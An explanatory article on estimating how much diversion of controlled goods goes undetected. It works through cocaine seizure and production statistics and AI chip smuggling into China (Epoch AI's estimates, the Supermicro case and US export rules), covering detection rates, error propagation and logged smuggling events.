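# Estimating the Undetected Share of Diverted Dual-Use Inputs

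## What is being estimated: seized, detected and total diversion

Dual-use inputs are goods that have ordinary uses but can also help someone make something dangerous or forbidden, and governments restrict trade in many of them. Water companies use potassium permanganate to treat drinking water, for example, and traffickers use it to refine cocaine. Advanced AI chips power chatbots and medical research, but the United States does not want the Chinese military to have them. Diversion means moving a controlled good out of a lawful supply chain to a user or place that the rules forbid. Authorities, journalists and companies find some of it, but nobody records the rest, so analysts have to estimate it.

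Cocaine has the longest history of such estimates. It is a finished drug rather than an input, but the estimation problem is similar. Police, customs officers and navies seize some shipments while others reach buyers, and governments have tried for decades to estimate the proportions. The smuggling of AI chips into China is a newer case with much less evidence. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian maker of AI servers, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

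The right policy depends on how much diversion goes undetected. Ten tonnes of seized cocaine is a heavy loss to traffickers who shipped twenty tonnes and a minor one to traffickers who shipped five hundred. The range of estimates for smuggled chips raises a similar problem. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives a low estimate at which smuggling is a secondary source of chips for China and most of the traffic has already led to an indictment or an investigation. At its high estimate, China gets more AI computing power from smugglers than from lawful channels. If the low estimate is right, a government could reasonably concentrate on prosecuting the rings it knows about, but if the high one is right, it would have to ask whether its controls work at all.

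### Interception and detection

A seizure occurs when authorities physically take goods. A detected case is any diversion that authorities, journalists or companies learn of, whether or not anyone stopped the goods. The interdiction rate is the share of everything smugglers try to move that authorities seize or otherwise stop. The detection rate is the share of all diversion that becomes known, at the time or later, and the undetected share is the remainder.

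A hypothetical example shows how the interdiction rate and the detection rate differ. Smugglers try to move 1,000 units in a year. Customs officers seize 100, and the other 900 arrive. Two years later the police arrest a broker whose records reveal 300 of the 900. The detection rate rises from 10% to 40%. The interdiction rate stays at 10% because those 300 units had already arrived.

The Supermicro case follows this pattern, if the allegations hold. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm there repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, including about $510 million worth in roughly three weeks of April and May 2025. Federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, some ten months later, in March 2026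 (Fortune, 2026). The arrest may have prevented later shipments. It greatly raised the detection rate for spring 2025 but did not change the interdiction rate for that period.

Epoch AI argues that illicit trade is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes the earlier transactions. It therefore assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illicit flows. The assumption seems fair for chips and similar goods, which leave invoices, shipping records and bank transfers. Cocaine leaves less evidence because buyers consume it.

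 Servers pass through companies that keep accounts, and an investigator with a warrant can read those accounts years later.

The detection rate for a given year keeps changing as more cases become public. Epoch AI notes a long gap between when US officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company and when an indictment made the allegations public. Other investigations may be under way now, so the count of known cases for 2025 will probably be larger in 2030 than it is today, even though the actual number of cases will be the same.

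Analysts also have to specify which total they mean. In the invented example, the detection rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, if the total covers everything smugglers attempted, and 300 out of 900, or 33%, if it covers only what arrived. Epoch AI leaves out attempts that it knows failed, so its total is the quantity that reached China. Combining a rate based on one total with a count based on the other gives a wrong answer even when both figures are right.

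### One equation with two unknowns

Let D be the detected amount, T the total and p the detection rate. By definition D = p × T, so T = D / p. Analysts can count D, at least roughly, but they cannot observe p or T, and the equation alone does not determine either.

Suppose that D is 300 units:

| Detection rate p | Total T | Undetected amount |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 375 | 75 |
| 25% | 1,200 | 900 |
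| 10% | 3,000 | 2,700 |

The three rates are the top, median and bottom of the range that Epoch AI gives for smuggled chips. Depending on the rate, the 300 known units could be nearly all of the diverted units or only a tenth of them.

Errors in p matter most when p is small, because the slope of T with respect to p is −D/p². Lowering the rate from 80% to 70% adds about 54 units to the total, while lowering it from 20% to 10% adds 1,500. Uncertainty about p also raises the expected total above the total calculated from the average rate. If an analyst thinks rates of 10% and 40% are equally likely, the average rate of 25% gives a total of 1,200, but the two possible totals are 3,000 and 750, which average 1,875.

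The equation is least useful when D is zero, because it then gives a total of zero for any p. Detecting no diversion is only weak evidence that none occurred. If smugglers send 20 shipments and each has an independent 5% chance of being detected, the chance that none is detected is 0.95^20, or about 36%. According to Reuters, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. His earlier statement was about D, but many listeners would have taken it to be about T.

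### Why a rise in seizures is ambiguous

A record year for seizures does not by itself show that enforcement is succeeding, as officials often claim, or that traffic is out of control, as critics often claim. Suppose detected diversion (D) was 300 last year, with a detection rate (p) of 25% and total diversion (T) of 1,200, and D is 450 this year. Traffic may have grown to 1,800 with detection unchanged, or detection may have improved to 37.5% with traffic unchanged. Detection may also have doubled to 50% while traffic fell by a quarter, to 900. The growth factor of D is the product of the growth factors of p and T, which in the last case is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

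Both terms, traffic and detection, have been changing for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025, partly because tighter controls made it more profitable. The trends in detection conflict. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the responsible agency's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. It estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, compared with an annual export-enforcement budget of about $55 million. Journalists, however, were looking harder, with six news outlets independently reporting large-scale smuggling.

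At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors' locations (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If the software works, known cases of smuggling could rise in 2027 even as total smuggling falls.

### What the chip rules forbid

Whether a shipment counts as diversion depends on the rules in force at the time, and the American rules on AI chips have changed often. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers them, introduced controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them in October 2023 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The revision covered more chips and stopped designers from selling products built to fall just below the earlier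 performance limits, according to Reuters. It also extended the controls to more countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China.

Nvidia's H20 chip for China complied with these rules. Chinese buyers lawfully imported almost $18 billion of H20s, by Epoch AI's count, before the US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that exports to China now needed a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result (Nvidia, 2025). Officials began reviewing licences in late July and granted some, but Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August that it had shipped nothing under them. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration had also announced it would take 15% of the proceeds from such sales but had not published a regulation to that effect. China then restricted H20 imports itself. An H20 exported to China without a licence was therefore legal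 in March 2025 but contraband in June.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to case-by-case license review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers. BIS kept a presumption of denial for more powerful chips, meaning that it normally refuses those licenses. Eastland reported that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling even the licensed H200s.

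The newest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as preventing companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipment. Before the rule, a Chinese firm could generally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia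 legally. Epoch AI counts only hardware that physically entered China, so its total excludes rented computing power.

### H100-equivalents and 90% intervals

Smuggled chips vary widely in computing power, so a plain count can mislead. Analysts convert counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second. In its list of cases, 400 older A100 chips equal 126 H100e, or about a third of an H100 each. A newer B200 is roughly 2.5 H100e.

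The estimated growth in chip smuggling depends on the unit. Epoch AI's central estimates rise by about two-thirds in number of chips, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. In H100 equivalents they triple, from 159,000 to 480,000. The rise is larger in this unit because smugglers had switched to more powerful chips.

Because p is unknown, a careful estimate of T is a range. A 90% interval is the range within which an estimator places the true value with 90% probability, given the model's assumptions. An analyst can calculate it by hand when only one input is uncertain. Suppose D is again 300 and the analyst's median for p is 25%, with a 5% chance that p is below 10% and a 5% chance that it is above 60%. The median for T is then 1,200, and the 90% interval is 500 to 3,000.

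When several inputs are uncertain, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose some allegations are false, and let r be the genuine share of D, so that T = r × D / p. A computer draws a random value for each input from the range the analyst chose. One draw might be r = 0.9 and p = 0.18, which gives T = 1,500. The next might be r = 0.7 and p = 0.40, which gives T = 525. After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the results, and the 500th and 9,500th are the ends of the 90% interval.

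Epoch AI's interval for all chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000. The width of this interval comes largely from the ranges the analysts chose for the inputs, whereas the margin of error in an opinion poll follows from the size of a random sample. The width also depends on whether the model lets the inputs vary together. If a model splits a year into three periods and draws each independently, high and low values tend to cancel, and the yearly total looks more certain than it is. Epoch AI ran into this problem with 2025 and corrected it by adding a shared random shock to all three periods.

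### Three ways to find the total

Some analysts estimate T without using D. For cocaine, they can start from how much traffickers produce, or log the smuggling voyages that intelligence agencies know about, including the successful ones. For chips, they can multiply the number of sellers in China by the quantity each one handles. They then divide D by T to get the detection rate, p, so any error in T also causes an error in p. If D is 300 and T is 1,500, p is 20%.

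Others estimate p, the chance of detection, and divide D by it. The best way to estimate p is to run a test. If investigators place 50 forbidden orders and the safeguards catch five, p is around 10%, provided that real smugglers behave like the testers. Without a test, analysts borrow a rate from a comparable offence, which is much less reliable. Epoch AI compares an estimate that depends on such a rate with one based on a count of sellers. Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially.

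We can also estimate p and T together from the pattern of detected cases. When customs officers and journalists search separately, the less their lists of smugglers overlap, the more smugglers both have probably missed. Biologists use the same principle to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every smuggler has some chance of being found, so the estimate would omit any ring that neither search could reach.

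## Estimating the total from production and consumption

If analysts know how much of a good people made and where most of it went, they can estimate how much traffickers moved without relying on detected cases. For a drug in a given year, the accounts should balance like this:

M = C + S + L + ΔK

M is the amount made, C the amount users consumed, and S the amount authorities seized. L is the amount smugglers lost to spoilage, accidents or throwing cargo overboard, and ΔK is the change in traffickers' stocks. Analysts rarely have figures for L or ΔK and usually set both to zero.

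The interdiction rate is S / M, where S is the quantity seized and M is estimated production. If there is no production estimate, analysts can estimate the total as consumption (C) plus seizures, which makes the rate S / (C + S). Suppose traffickers make an estimated 1,000 tonnes, police seize 300 and users consume 500. The rate is 30% based on production and 37.5% based on consumption. The two totals differ by 200 tonnes, which may be in storage or may never have existed because production was overestimated.

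### Seized cocaine as a share of production

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) publishes the most widely used figures for cocaine. It estimates production and collects seizure totals from governments by questionnaire. For 2023, a summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, reports 3,708 tonnes produced and 2,275 tonnes seized, a ratio of 61%. For 2024, UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* puts production at 4,100 tonnes, within a range of 3,800 to 4,700.

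An exact seizure total for 2024 is harder to find. Swissinfo's *La producción mundial de cocaína se cuadriplica en una década*, a news agency report on the *World Drug Report 2026*, gives "more than 2,400 tonnes", and other published figures are consistent with this. *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds* (Palacios, 2026) reports that Colombia seized about 966 tonnes, or roughly 40% of the world total, which implies about 2,400. UNODC's *Trends in global seizures* reports that the weight seized rose by 70% between 2020 and 2024. The reference site Drug War Facts quotes a 2020 total of 1,424 tonnes, so the 2024 total should be about 2,420.

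Dividing 2,400 by 4,100 gives 59%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of the world's cocaine that governments seize. The production figure is for pure cocaine, as Cyprus Mail's *Global trade in cocaine methamphetamine is booming* (2026) notes, while seizures are often measured in bulk weight, which includes cutting agents and moisture. UNODC's *Metadata Information* says that accurate purity adjustments are generally not feasible, because they would need purity data for each case or a properly calibrated average.

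Double counting inflates the numerator too. Large seizures at sea often involve several agencies, sometimes from several countries, and more than one may report the same cocaine. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2012*, in a passage reproduced by the reference site Drug Policy Facts, could not rule this out and judged the reported total likely to be too high.

Nobody has measured either error, so any correction is only an illustration. If seized cocaine is 60% pure on average and 10% of the reported weight is double counted, the 2023 seizures would have contained 2,275 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 1,229 tonnes, of pure cocaine. That is 33% of production, a little over half the raw ratio.

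The 60% figure is probably too low. UNODC's *Cocaine purities* puts the 2024 average at 68.9% at the wholesale level and 59.4% at the retail level, and authorities seize most of the weight in wholesale loads. Cocaine is also purer near its source, at 76% in the Americas outside North America compared with 67% in Europe. South America accounted for 64% of the weight seized in 2024, according to UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*. Assigning 76% purity to that share and 68% to the rest gives an average of about 73%.

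| Assumptions for 2024 | Pure cocaine seized (tonnes) | Share of 4,100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures taken as pure, no double counting | 2,400 | 59% |
| 73% pure, no double counting | 1,752 | 43% |
| 73% pure, 10% double counting | 1,577 | 38% |
| 60% pure, 10% double counting | 1,296 | 32% |

UNODC's production range widens the three corrected figures to between 28% and 46%. This still assumes that governments report honestly. Colombia One's *Cocaine Seizures Increase in Colombia, and Venezuela is the Main Route* cites a warning from InSight Crime, which researches organised crime in Latin America, that Venezuela's official seizure figures should be treated with caution because its data are not very transparent.

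### Doubts about the production estimate

UN officials have distrusted a high cocaine interdiction rate before. In 2000 UNODC's predecessor reported a rate of 46% for 1998, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction Estimate Accuracy*. The office thought this looked extremely high compared with 17% for opiates, and calculated that a similar volume of seizures in 1999 would raise it to 50%. It concluded that its own production estimate for 1999, 765 tonnes, was open to doubt. But at a press briefing in September 2000, its head, Pino Arlacchi, said that authorities had seized almost half of all marketable cocaine over the previous five years, whereas in earlier decades 10% had counted as very good (United Nations, 2000).

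The comparison with opiates is weak evidence by itself. Farrel (1995), in *Global Rate of Interception of Illicit Opiates and Cocaine 1980-94*, also found a much higher interception rate for cocaine, perhaps a third or more in the early 1990s against less than a fifth for opiates, and attributed the difference to greater American enforcement.

A separate American calculation for the same years gives better grounds for doubt. *Estimate of Cocaine Availability in the United States*, by the Cocaine Working Group of US intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, lists production, seizures and consumption for 1996 to 2001. Its seizure figures come from the government's database of smuggling events and add up to 284 tonnes for 1998. The group estimated that year's production at 988 tonnes, after adjusting for the 86% purity of exported cocaine. That gives a seizure rate of about 29%, compared with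 the UN's 46%.

The purity adjustment explains only a small part of the gap, since the American figure would be 33% without it. The UN's 1999 seizure rate of 50% on 765 tonnes implies about 380 tonnes seized, whereas the American list for that year adds up to 275 tonnes. Double counting could explain some of the difference, as could seizures by American state and local police, which the group left out because it had no reliable total.

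Production estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about yield. The working group multiplied the area under coca, which it took mainly from satellite images, by estimates of leaf yield, cocaine content and laboratory efficiency. After new research by the US Drug Enforcement Administration in 2001, it raised the assumed efficiency of one processing stage in Colombia from about 45% to 69%, and applied the new figure to every year back to 1995. The estimate of Colombian output from the same fields rose by about half. With seizures unchanged, an interdiction rate calculated from that output would have fallen by about a third.

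UNODC's recent figures are also sensitive to yield. UNODC estimates that coca cultivation in 2024, at 385,100 hectares, was almost three times its 2014 level, but that production was more than four times as high, so output per hectare must have risen by roughly 40%. Without that rise, production in 2024 would have been about 2,900 tonnes, and the interdiction rate in the last row of the table would be 44% instead of 32%.

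These are also estimates of *potential* production. The American group assumed that farmers harvest every leaf and laboratories process all of it, which overstates output and so understates the interdiction rate. Overstated seizures inflate the rate, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

UNODC reports a correlation of 0.95 between manufacture and seizures from 2005 to 2024. In an earlier edition of its report, quoted by Drug War Facts, it interpreted a similar figure as a sign that interception had kept pace with supply. That may be true, but the correlation does not show what share of production was seized. It would have been 1 whether governments had seized exactly 10% of production every year or exactly 60%. Two quantities that both grow for twenty years tend to correlate strongly anyway. Farrel suggested that interception itself also drives up cultivation and manufacture.

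### Starting from consumption

Consumption data offer a check on these estimates, and the global figures for cocaine are hard to reconcile. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* calculates that the amount of cocaine left for users after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. According to Swissinfo, the number of users rose by only 38% over a decade, to 25 million. If both figures are right, the cocaine available per user nearly tripled.

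Some of that is plausible, because the average purity of retail cocaine rose from 43.5% in 2010 to 59.4% in 2024, so a user who buys the same weight now gets about 37% more of the drug. But even after allowing for the full rise in purity, each user would have to be buying about twice as much as before. UNODC suggests that people may be using cocaine in more harmful ways, or that it may have reached new markets that the data do not yet capture. Traffickers may also be holding larger stocks, or production may be lower than UNODC estimates. If the production estimate is too high, the true interdiction rate is higher than the rate in the corrected table, which can stay as it is if surveys have missed users.

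The American working group made the same comparison for one country. It calculated how much cocaine should have reached American users by subtracting losses from production, then set the answer beside a separate estimate of what Americans consumed. In tonnes of pure cocaine:

| Year | Left over from production | Estimated from consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 441 | 301 |
| 1997 | 380 | 275 |
| 1998 | 294 | 267 |
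| 1999 | 242 | 271 |
| 2000 | 246 | 259 |
| 2001 | 266 | 259 |

In 1996, authorities seized about 136 tonnes of pure cocaine on its way to the United States or inside it. With consumption estimated at 301 tonnes, that was 136 / (136 + 301), or 31%, of the cocaine bound for American users. Using the production estimate, it was 24%. By 2001 both methods gave about 32%, so enforcement improved markedly by the production method but hardly changed by the consumption method.

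Consumption is hard to measure because the usual method is to multiply the number of users by the amount each one takes, and household surveys are most likely to miss heavy users, who consume most of the cocaine. The working group had doubts about its count of heavy users and put more confidence in trends than in absolute amounts.

In 2009 Neil McKeganey and colleagues applied the demand-side method to heroin in Scotland and estimated that the authorities seized only about 1% of what users there consumed. This is far below the global rate for opiates that UN officials reported in 2000, but the Scottish rate excludes loads that customs officers stop on the way, such as in Turkey or at an English port. It therefore measures how much police take out of a local market, not how much smugglers lose along the whole route.

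Chemists can estimate drug consumption without surveys by measuring drugs in sewage, as a national programme in Australia does. People who take cocaine excrete part of it as a metabolite. Analysts multiply the concentration of the metabolite by the volume of sewage, adjust for the difference in molecular weight between the drug and the metabolite, and divide by the fraction of a dose that people excrete in this form. Suppose that a city's sewage carries 200 grams of the metabolite a day, the weight adjustment is 1.05 and people excrete 35% of a dose this way. The city then consumes 200 × 1.05 / 0.35 = 600 grams a day, or 219 kilograms a year. If police seized 50 kilograms of pure cocaine in the same year, the seizure rate is 50 / (219 + 50), or 19%.

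If the excreted fraction is 30%, consumption is 700 grams a day and the rate falls to 16%. That error is modest compared with those in the global production figures. However, the method covers only people connected to the sewers that chemists sample, and it cannot show whether smugglers are storing drugs or shipping them on to another country.

### Why small differences between large numbers mislead

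The American worksheet is also a good example of how subtraction magnifies errors. In 2001 the group started from potential production, expressed in tonnes at export purity, and subtracted as follows:

| Item, 2001 | Tonnes | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Potential production | | 1,127 |
| Seized in South America | 78 | 1,049 |
| Consumed in South America | 205 | 844 |
| Seized on the way to other markets or in them | 54 | 790 |
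| Consumed in other markets | 246 | 544 |
| Seized on the way to the United States or inside it | 160 | 384 |
| Consumed in transit countries | 42 | 341 |

The last line differs by one tonne because of rounding. At 78% purity, 341 tonnes contain 266 tonnes of pure cocaine.

The group put the statistical error in the cultivation estimate at about 10%, or 88 tonnes of pure cocaine on production of 879 tonnes. The same 88-tonne error is a third of the final figure of 266 tonnes. The group considered foreign consumption its least precise input. If its estimate of that consumption was 20% too low, the final figure would drop by another 77 tonnes.

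Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Here that is √(88² + 77²), or about 117 tonnes, so the supply-side figure for 2001 is roughly 150 to 380 tonnes. The consumption estimate of 259 tonnes falls inside this range, but so would an estimate of 160 or 370, so the close agreement in 2001 is weaker evidence than it looks. The agencies cautioned against drawing conclusions from year-to-year changes.

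If an analyst subtracts B from A and the errors are independent, the error in the difference is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the errors in A and B. For example, if A is 1,000 and B is 950, each with an error of 5%, the difference is 50 with an error of about 69. The true difference could therefore be zero, or more than double the estimate.

Ratios are much less sensitive than subtraction to errors in the production estimate. If true production is 10% below the estimate, an interdiction rate of 32% becomes about 36%, a small change compared with the uncertainty about purity. But calculating the rate requires a seizure total, and for most diverted inputs authorities seize or report too little for the ratio to be informative, so analysts have to use subtraction.

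### Precursor chemicals

Satellites can photograph coca fields but not the laboratories that make synthetic drugs. Cyprus Mail reports that UNODC used the growth in seizures to infer that methamphetamine production is growing by 13% a year. An interdiction rate calculated from such an estimate would be circular, because the estimate is itself based on seizures.

Analysts can independently estimate how much of a precursor chemical was diverted if they know something about the final product. They multiply the estimated output of the drug by the amount of the chemical that laboratories typically need per tonne, then add the amount of the chemical seized. Apart from changes in stocks, the result is the amount that traffickers must have diverted. Heroin is the standard case because its makers need acetic anhydride, an industrial chemical with a large lawful market, and UNODC estimates the size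 of the opium harvest.

Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts estimate laboratories need 400 tonnes of a controlled chemical in a year, and authorities seize 40 tonnes before it arrives. Traffickers would then have diverted 440 tonnes and lost 9% to seizures. If the true need was only 200 tonnes, because laboratories waste less than analysts assume or use a substitute, the seizure rate is 17%. If it was 800 tonnes, the rate is 5%. In all three cases most of the chemical got through, which is enough to know for many policy purposes.

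The method works only when analysts start from the illicit end, where the quantities are small and diversion is most of the total. In the lawful trade, if factories around the world make 2 million tonnes of the chemical and legitimate customers report using it, the 440 diverted tonnes are 0.02% of the total, and a rounding error in one large country's returns would conceal them.

### AI chips: sales, customs records and owners

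For AI chips the position is reversed. A few companies design nearly all the advanced ones and publish their revenue, so the amount produced is much better known than it is for cocaine. The uncertainty is about where the chips went. Chips also outlast their use, so analysts can balance a stock instead of a yearly flow:

chips sold = chips with known lawful owners + smuggled chips + chips in transit, in storage, scrapped or with owners nobody has identified

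Sales records can mislead estimates of the smuggled share because companies do not necessarily report sales by destination. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore, or about $23.5 billion out of roughly $130 billion. Singapore has far too few data centres to use that much hardware, so some observers took the figure as a sign of smuggling. Nvidia explained in its annual report that the 18% reflected where customers were billed, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion.

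A company can have its Singapore office pay for servers that a manufacturer in Taiwan delivers to a data centre in Texas. The $21 billion gap between billing and shipping is therefore very weak evidence of diversion. The low shipping figure does not rule out diversion either. A smuggler could pay in Singapore, take delivery in Malaysia and send the servers on to China, and none of them would count towards Singapore's 2% share of shipments.

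Customs records are closer to physical movement and can work well for lawful trade. Importers had no reason to hide the H20 chips they bought legally before April 2025, for example. But smugglers can declare servers as something else or not declare them at all. Customs categories for computers and processors also cover many ordinary products, so the records may give a value and a weight but not the model of chip.

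If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, the servers could have entered Southeast Asia as ordinary imports, and only their onward shipment would have been missing from trade records. To detect the diversion, an analyst would have had to check whether the region's data centres could account for all the servers it had imported.

The remaining approach is to estimate the holdings of large cloud companies, AI developers and governments from their accounts and announcements, and subtract these from total sales. If designers had sold 10 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and researchers could trace 9.34 million to lawful owners, 660,000 would be left over, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling. With a 5% error in each total (500,000 and 467,000), the error in the difference would be about 684,000, so the remainder could be zero or 1.3 million. Even if every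 other term in the equation were known, researchers could not use this method to distinguish a trivial smuggling problem from one twice the size of Epoch AI's central estimate.

The same subtraction becomes useful for a single country or company, where diverted chips may be a large part of the total. Suppose a country imports $5 billion of AI servers and its known data centres hold $3 billion of them. With a 10% error on each figure, the gap is $2 billion, give or take about $600 million, and measurement error alone is unlikely to explain it. Suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, rest on a similar gap between the chips it bought and the chips that anyone could locate. However, the gap does not show where the servers are. They may be in China, in a warehouse waiting for a power connection, or running in a data centre that the owner has not disclosed.

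## Estimating the total from logged smuggling events

In 1989 American drug agencies set out to intercept half of all incoming cocaine by 1999, and a year later they raised the goal to 65%. They knew how much they seized, but they could only estimate the total from production and consumption, and those estimates varied too widely to show whether they were nearing the goal. In the early 1990s the White House drug policy office therefore started a list of individual smuggling trips. If analysts log every trip they learn of, including the successful ones, they can add up the loads without estimating production or consumption.

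The list became the Consolidated Counterdrug Database (CCDB). In *Reliable drug war data* (2020), the geographer Kendra McSweeney pieced together how it works from correspondence with officials and audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The database's cocaine records go back to 1991 and cover the "transit zone" of the Caribbean, the Gulf of Mexico, the eastern Pacific, Central America and Mexico.

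### From a tip to a record

A record usually starts with a tip. Many of the most useful tips come from informants, but agencies also rely on wiretaps, radar, satellite images and financial records. American officials enter most of these tips as "drug movement alerts" in a Defense Intelligence Agency system. CCDB analysts add candidates from Coast Guard reports, other agencies' databases, and foreign police forces and navies.

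Every three months, representatives of the agencies meet, usually at the headquarters of Joint Interagency Task Force South, the military-led unit that tracks smugglers in the transit zone. They reject any candidate event that lacks corroborating evidence of cocaine on board. From fiscal year 2013 to 2018, alerts averaged 5,509 a year, and 46% of them never entered the database. The representatives also remove duplicates, a safeguard that UN seizure totals lack, and decide which agency gets credit for a seizure.

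Each record gives the route, the type of vessel, the weight of cocaine and the outcome. The outcome is "delivered" if nobody stopped the trip, "seized" if authorities took the cocaine, and "lost" if the smugglers destroyed it, threw it overboard or turned back. Officials count seized and lost cocaine together as "removed", so their removal rate is a form of interdiction rate.

Officials can weigh a seized load. For a boat that got away, analysts estimate the load from the cargo capacity of that type of boat, and sometimes they infer the type from its speed and course. Because more than nine in ten logged trips succeed, nearly all the tonnage in the database is an estimate. Suppose analysts log 100 boats, and patrols catch eight of them with 800 kg each. If analysts assume the other 92 carried 1,200 kg each, the total is 117 tonnes and the interdiction rate by weight is 5.5%. If those boats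 really carried 800 kg too, the total is 80 tonnes and the rate is 8%.

### How many logged trips the authorities stop

McSweeney took these annual counts from Defense Department audits. They cover boats and aircraft, and interceptions by any country's forces.

| Fiscal year | Alerts | Logged trips | Share of alerts logged | Trips intercepted | Share of logged trips intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
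| 2013 | 2,999 | 1,482 | 49% | 93 | 6.3% |
| 2014 | 3,453 | 1,397 | 40% | 135 | 9.7% |
| 2015 | 4,294 | 2,218 | 52% | 192 | 8.7% |
| 2016 | 6,489 | 4,575 | 71% | 322 | 7.0% |
| 2017 | 7,646 | 4,251 | 56% | 309 | 7.3% |
| 2018 | 8,172 | 3,854 | 47% | 245 | 6.4% |

The yearly rates average 7.5%. The Coast Guard's own rate, measured by weight, was similar. In 2017 it removed 224 tonnes, or 8.2% of the logged cocaine on non-commercial vessels, and about 2,500 tonnes got past it.

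These rates depend on how strictly officials vetted the alerts. The share they accepted ranged from 40% to 71%, and nobody outside the meetings can tell how much of the variation came from better evidence and how much from looser standards. If they had accepted 71% of alerts in 2018, as they did in 2016, there would have been about 5,760 logged trips and an interception rate of 4.3%. At the 2014 acceptance rate of 40%, the interception rate would have been 7.4%, which is still low.

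Trends are less reliable. Logged trips doubled between 2015 and 2016, but alerts rose by only 51%. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reports that logged maritime flow rose from 1.4 million to over 2.9 million kilograms, and attributes the increase to a pause in the destruction of Colombian coca fields during peace talks. The pause may well explain much of the rise, but the higher acceptance rate probably explains some of it.

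All these rates cover only known trips. If cocaine smugglers actually made 5,000 trips by sea in 2018, the agencies detected 77% of them and intercepted 4.9%.

### What the log leaves out

The CCDB largely misses cocaine on container ships and other commercial vessels, because the task force looks for unusual boat traffic. A similar log of dual-use inputs would miss a much larger share, since someone diverting chemicals or servers can send them as ordinary freight. The CCDB is most reliable on bulk loads heading north out of South America, and it under-reports movements by land or along the coast after a first landing.

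The hardest problem to correct is what CCDB staff call the "spotlight effect". Agencies know most about smuggling where they concentrate their patrols and informants, so they log more trips there and fewer elsewhere. An Institute for Defense Analyses study, quoted by McSweeney, called the database "as much a measure of situational awareness as of actual movements". Smugglers can also adapt faster than the agencies watching them, and in 1998 alone they changed their main routes and their types of boats and planes.

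Calculating the interception rate from logged events alone can make enforcement look better as it gets worse. In a hypothetical example, smugglers send 1,000 boats a year. Agencies log 450 and intercept 40, so the recorded interception rate is 8.9% and the true rate is 4%. The next year smugglers send 1,000 boats again, but the agencies lose half their surveillance flights, log only 225 boats and intercept 30. The recorded rate rises to 13.3%, although the true rate has fallen to 3%. Something like this has probably happened. According to McSweeney, the Coast Guard beat its removal rate target only once in nine years, and a GAO audit attributed that to the spotlight effect.

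The log may again have missed more trips than usual between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, because there were fewer drug patrols to detect them. The Coast Guard moved ships and aircraft from drug patrols to migrant patrols over that period, and its drug patrol hours fell by 62%, according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026). In 2023 it supplied half of the cutters that the task force asked for, compared with 96% two years earlier. Allied navies filled part of the gap.

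### Why the published rates differ so much

Officials and researchers have published interdiction rates for cocaine that range from 6% to 87%. They divide by different things:

| Published rate | What authorities stopped | What it is divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 64.5% (2017) | 1,275 tonnes seized worldwide, in bulk weight | 1,976 tonnes of pure cocaine produced worldwide |
| 8.2% (2017) | 224 tonnes that the Coast Guard removed | Logged cocaine on non-commercial vessels in the transit zone |
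| 6% (2018) | 245 trips that any force intercepted | 3,854 logged trips |
| 87% (published 2011) | Trips that the task force disrupted | Trips that it monitored |

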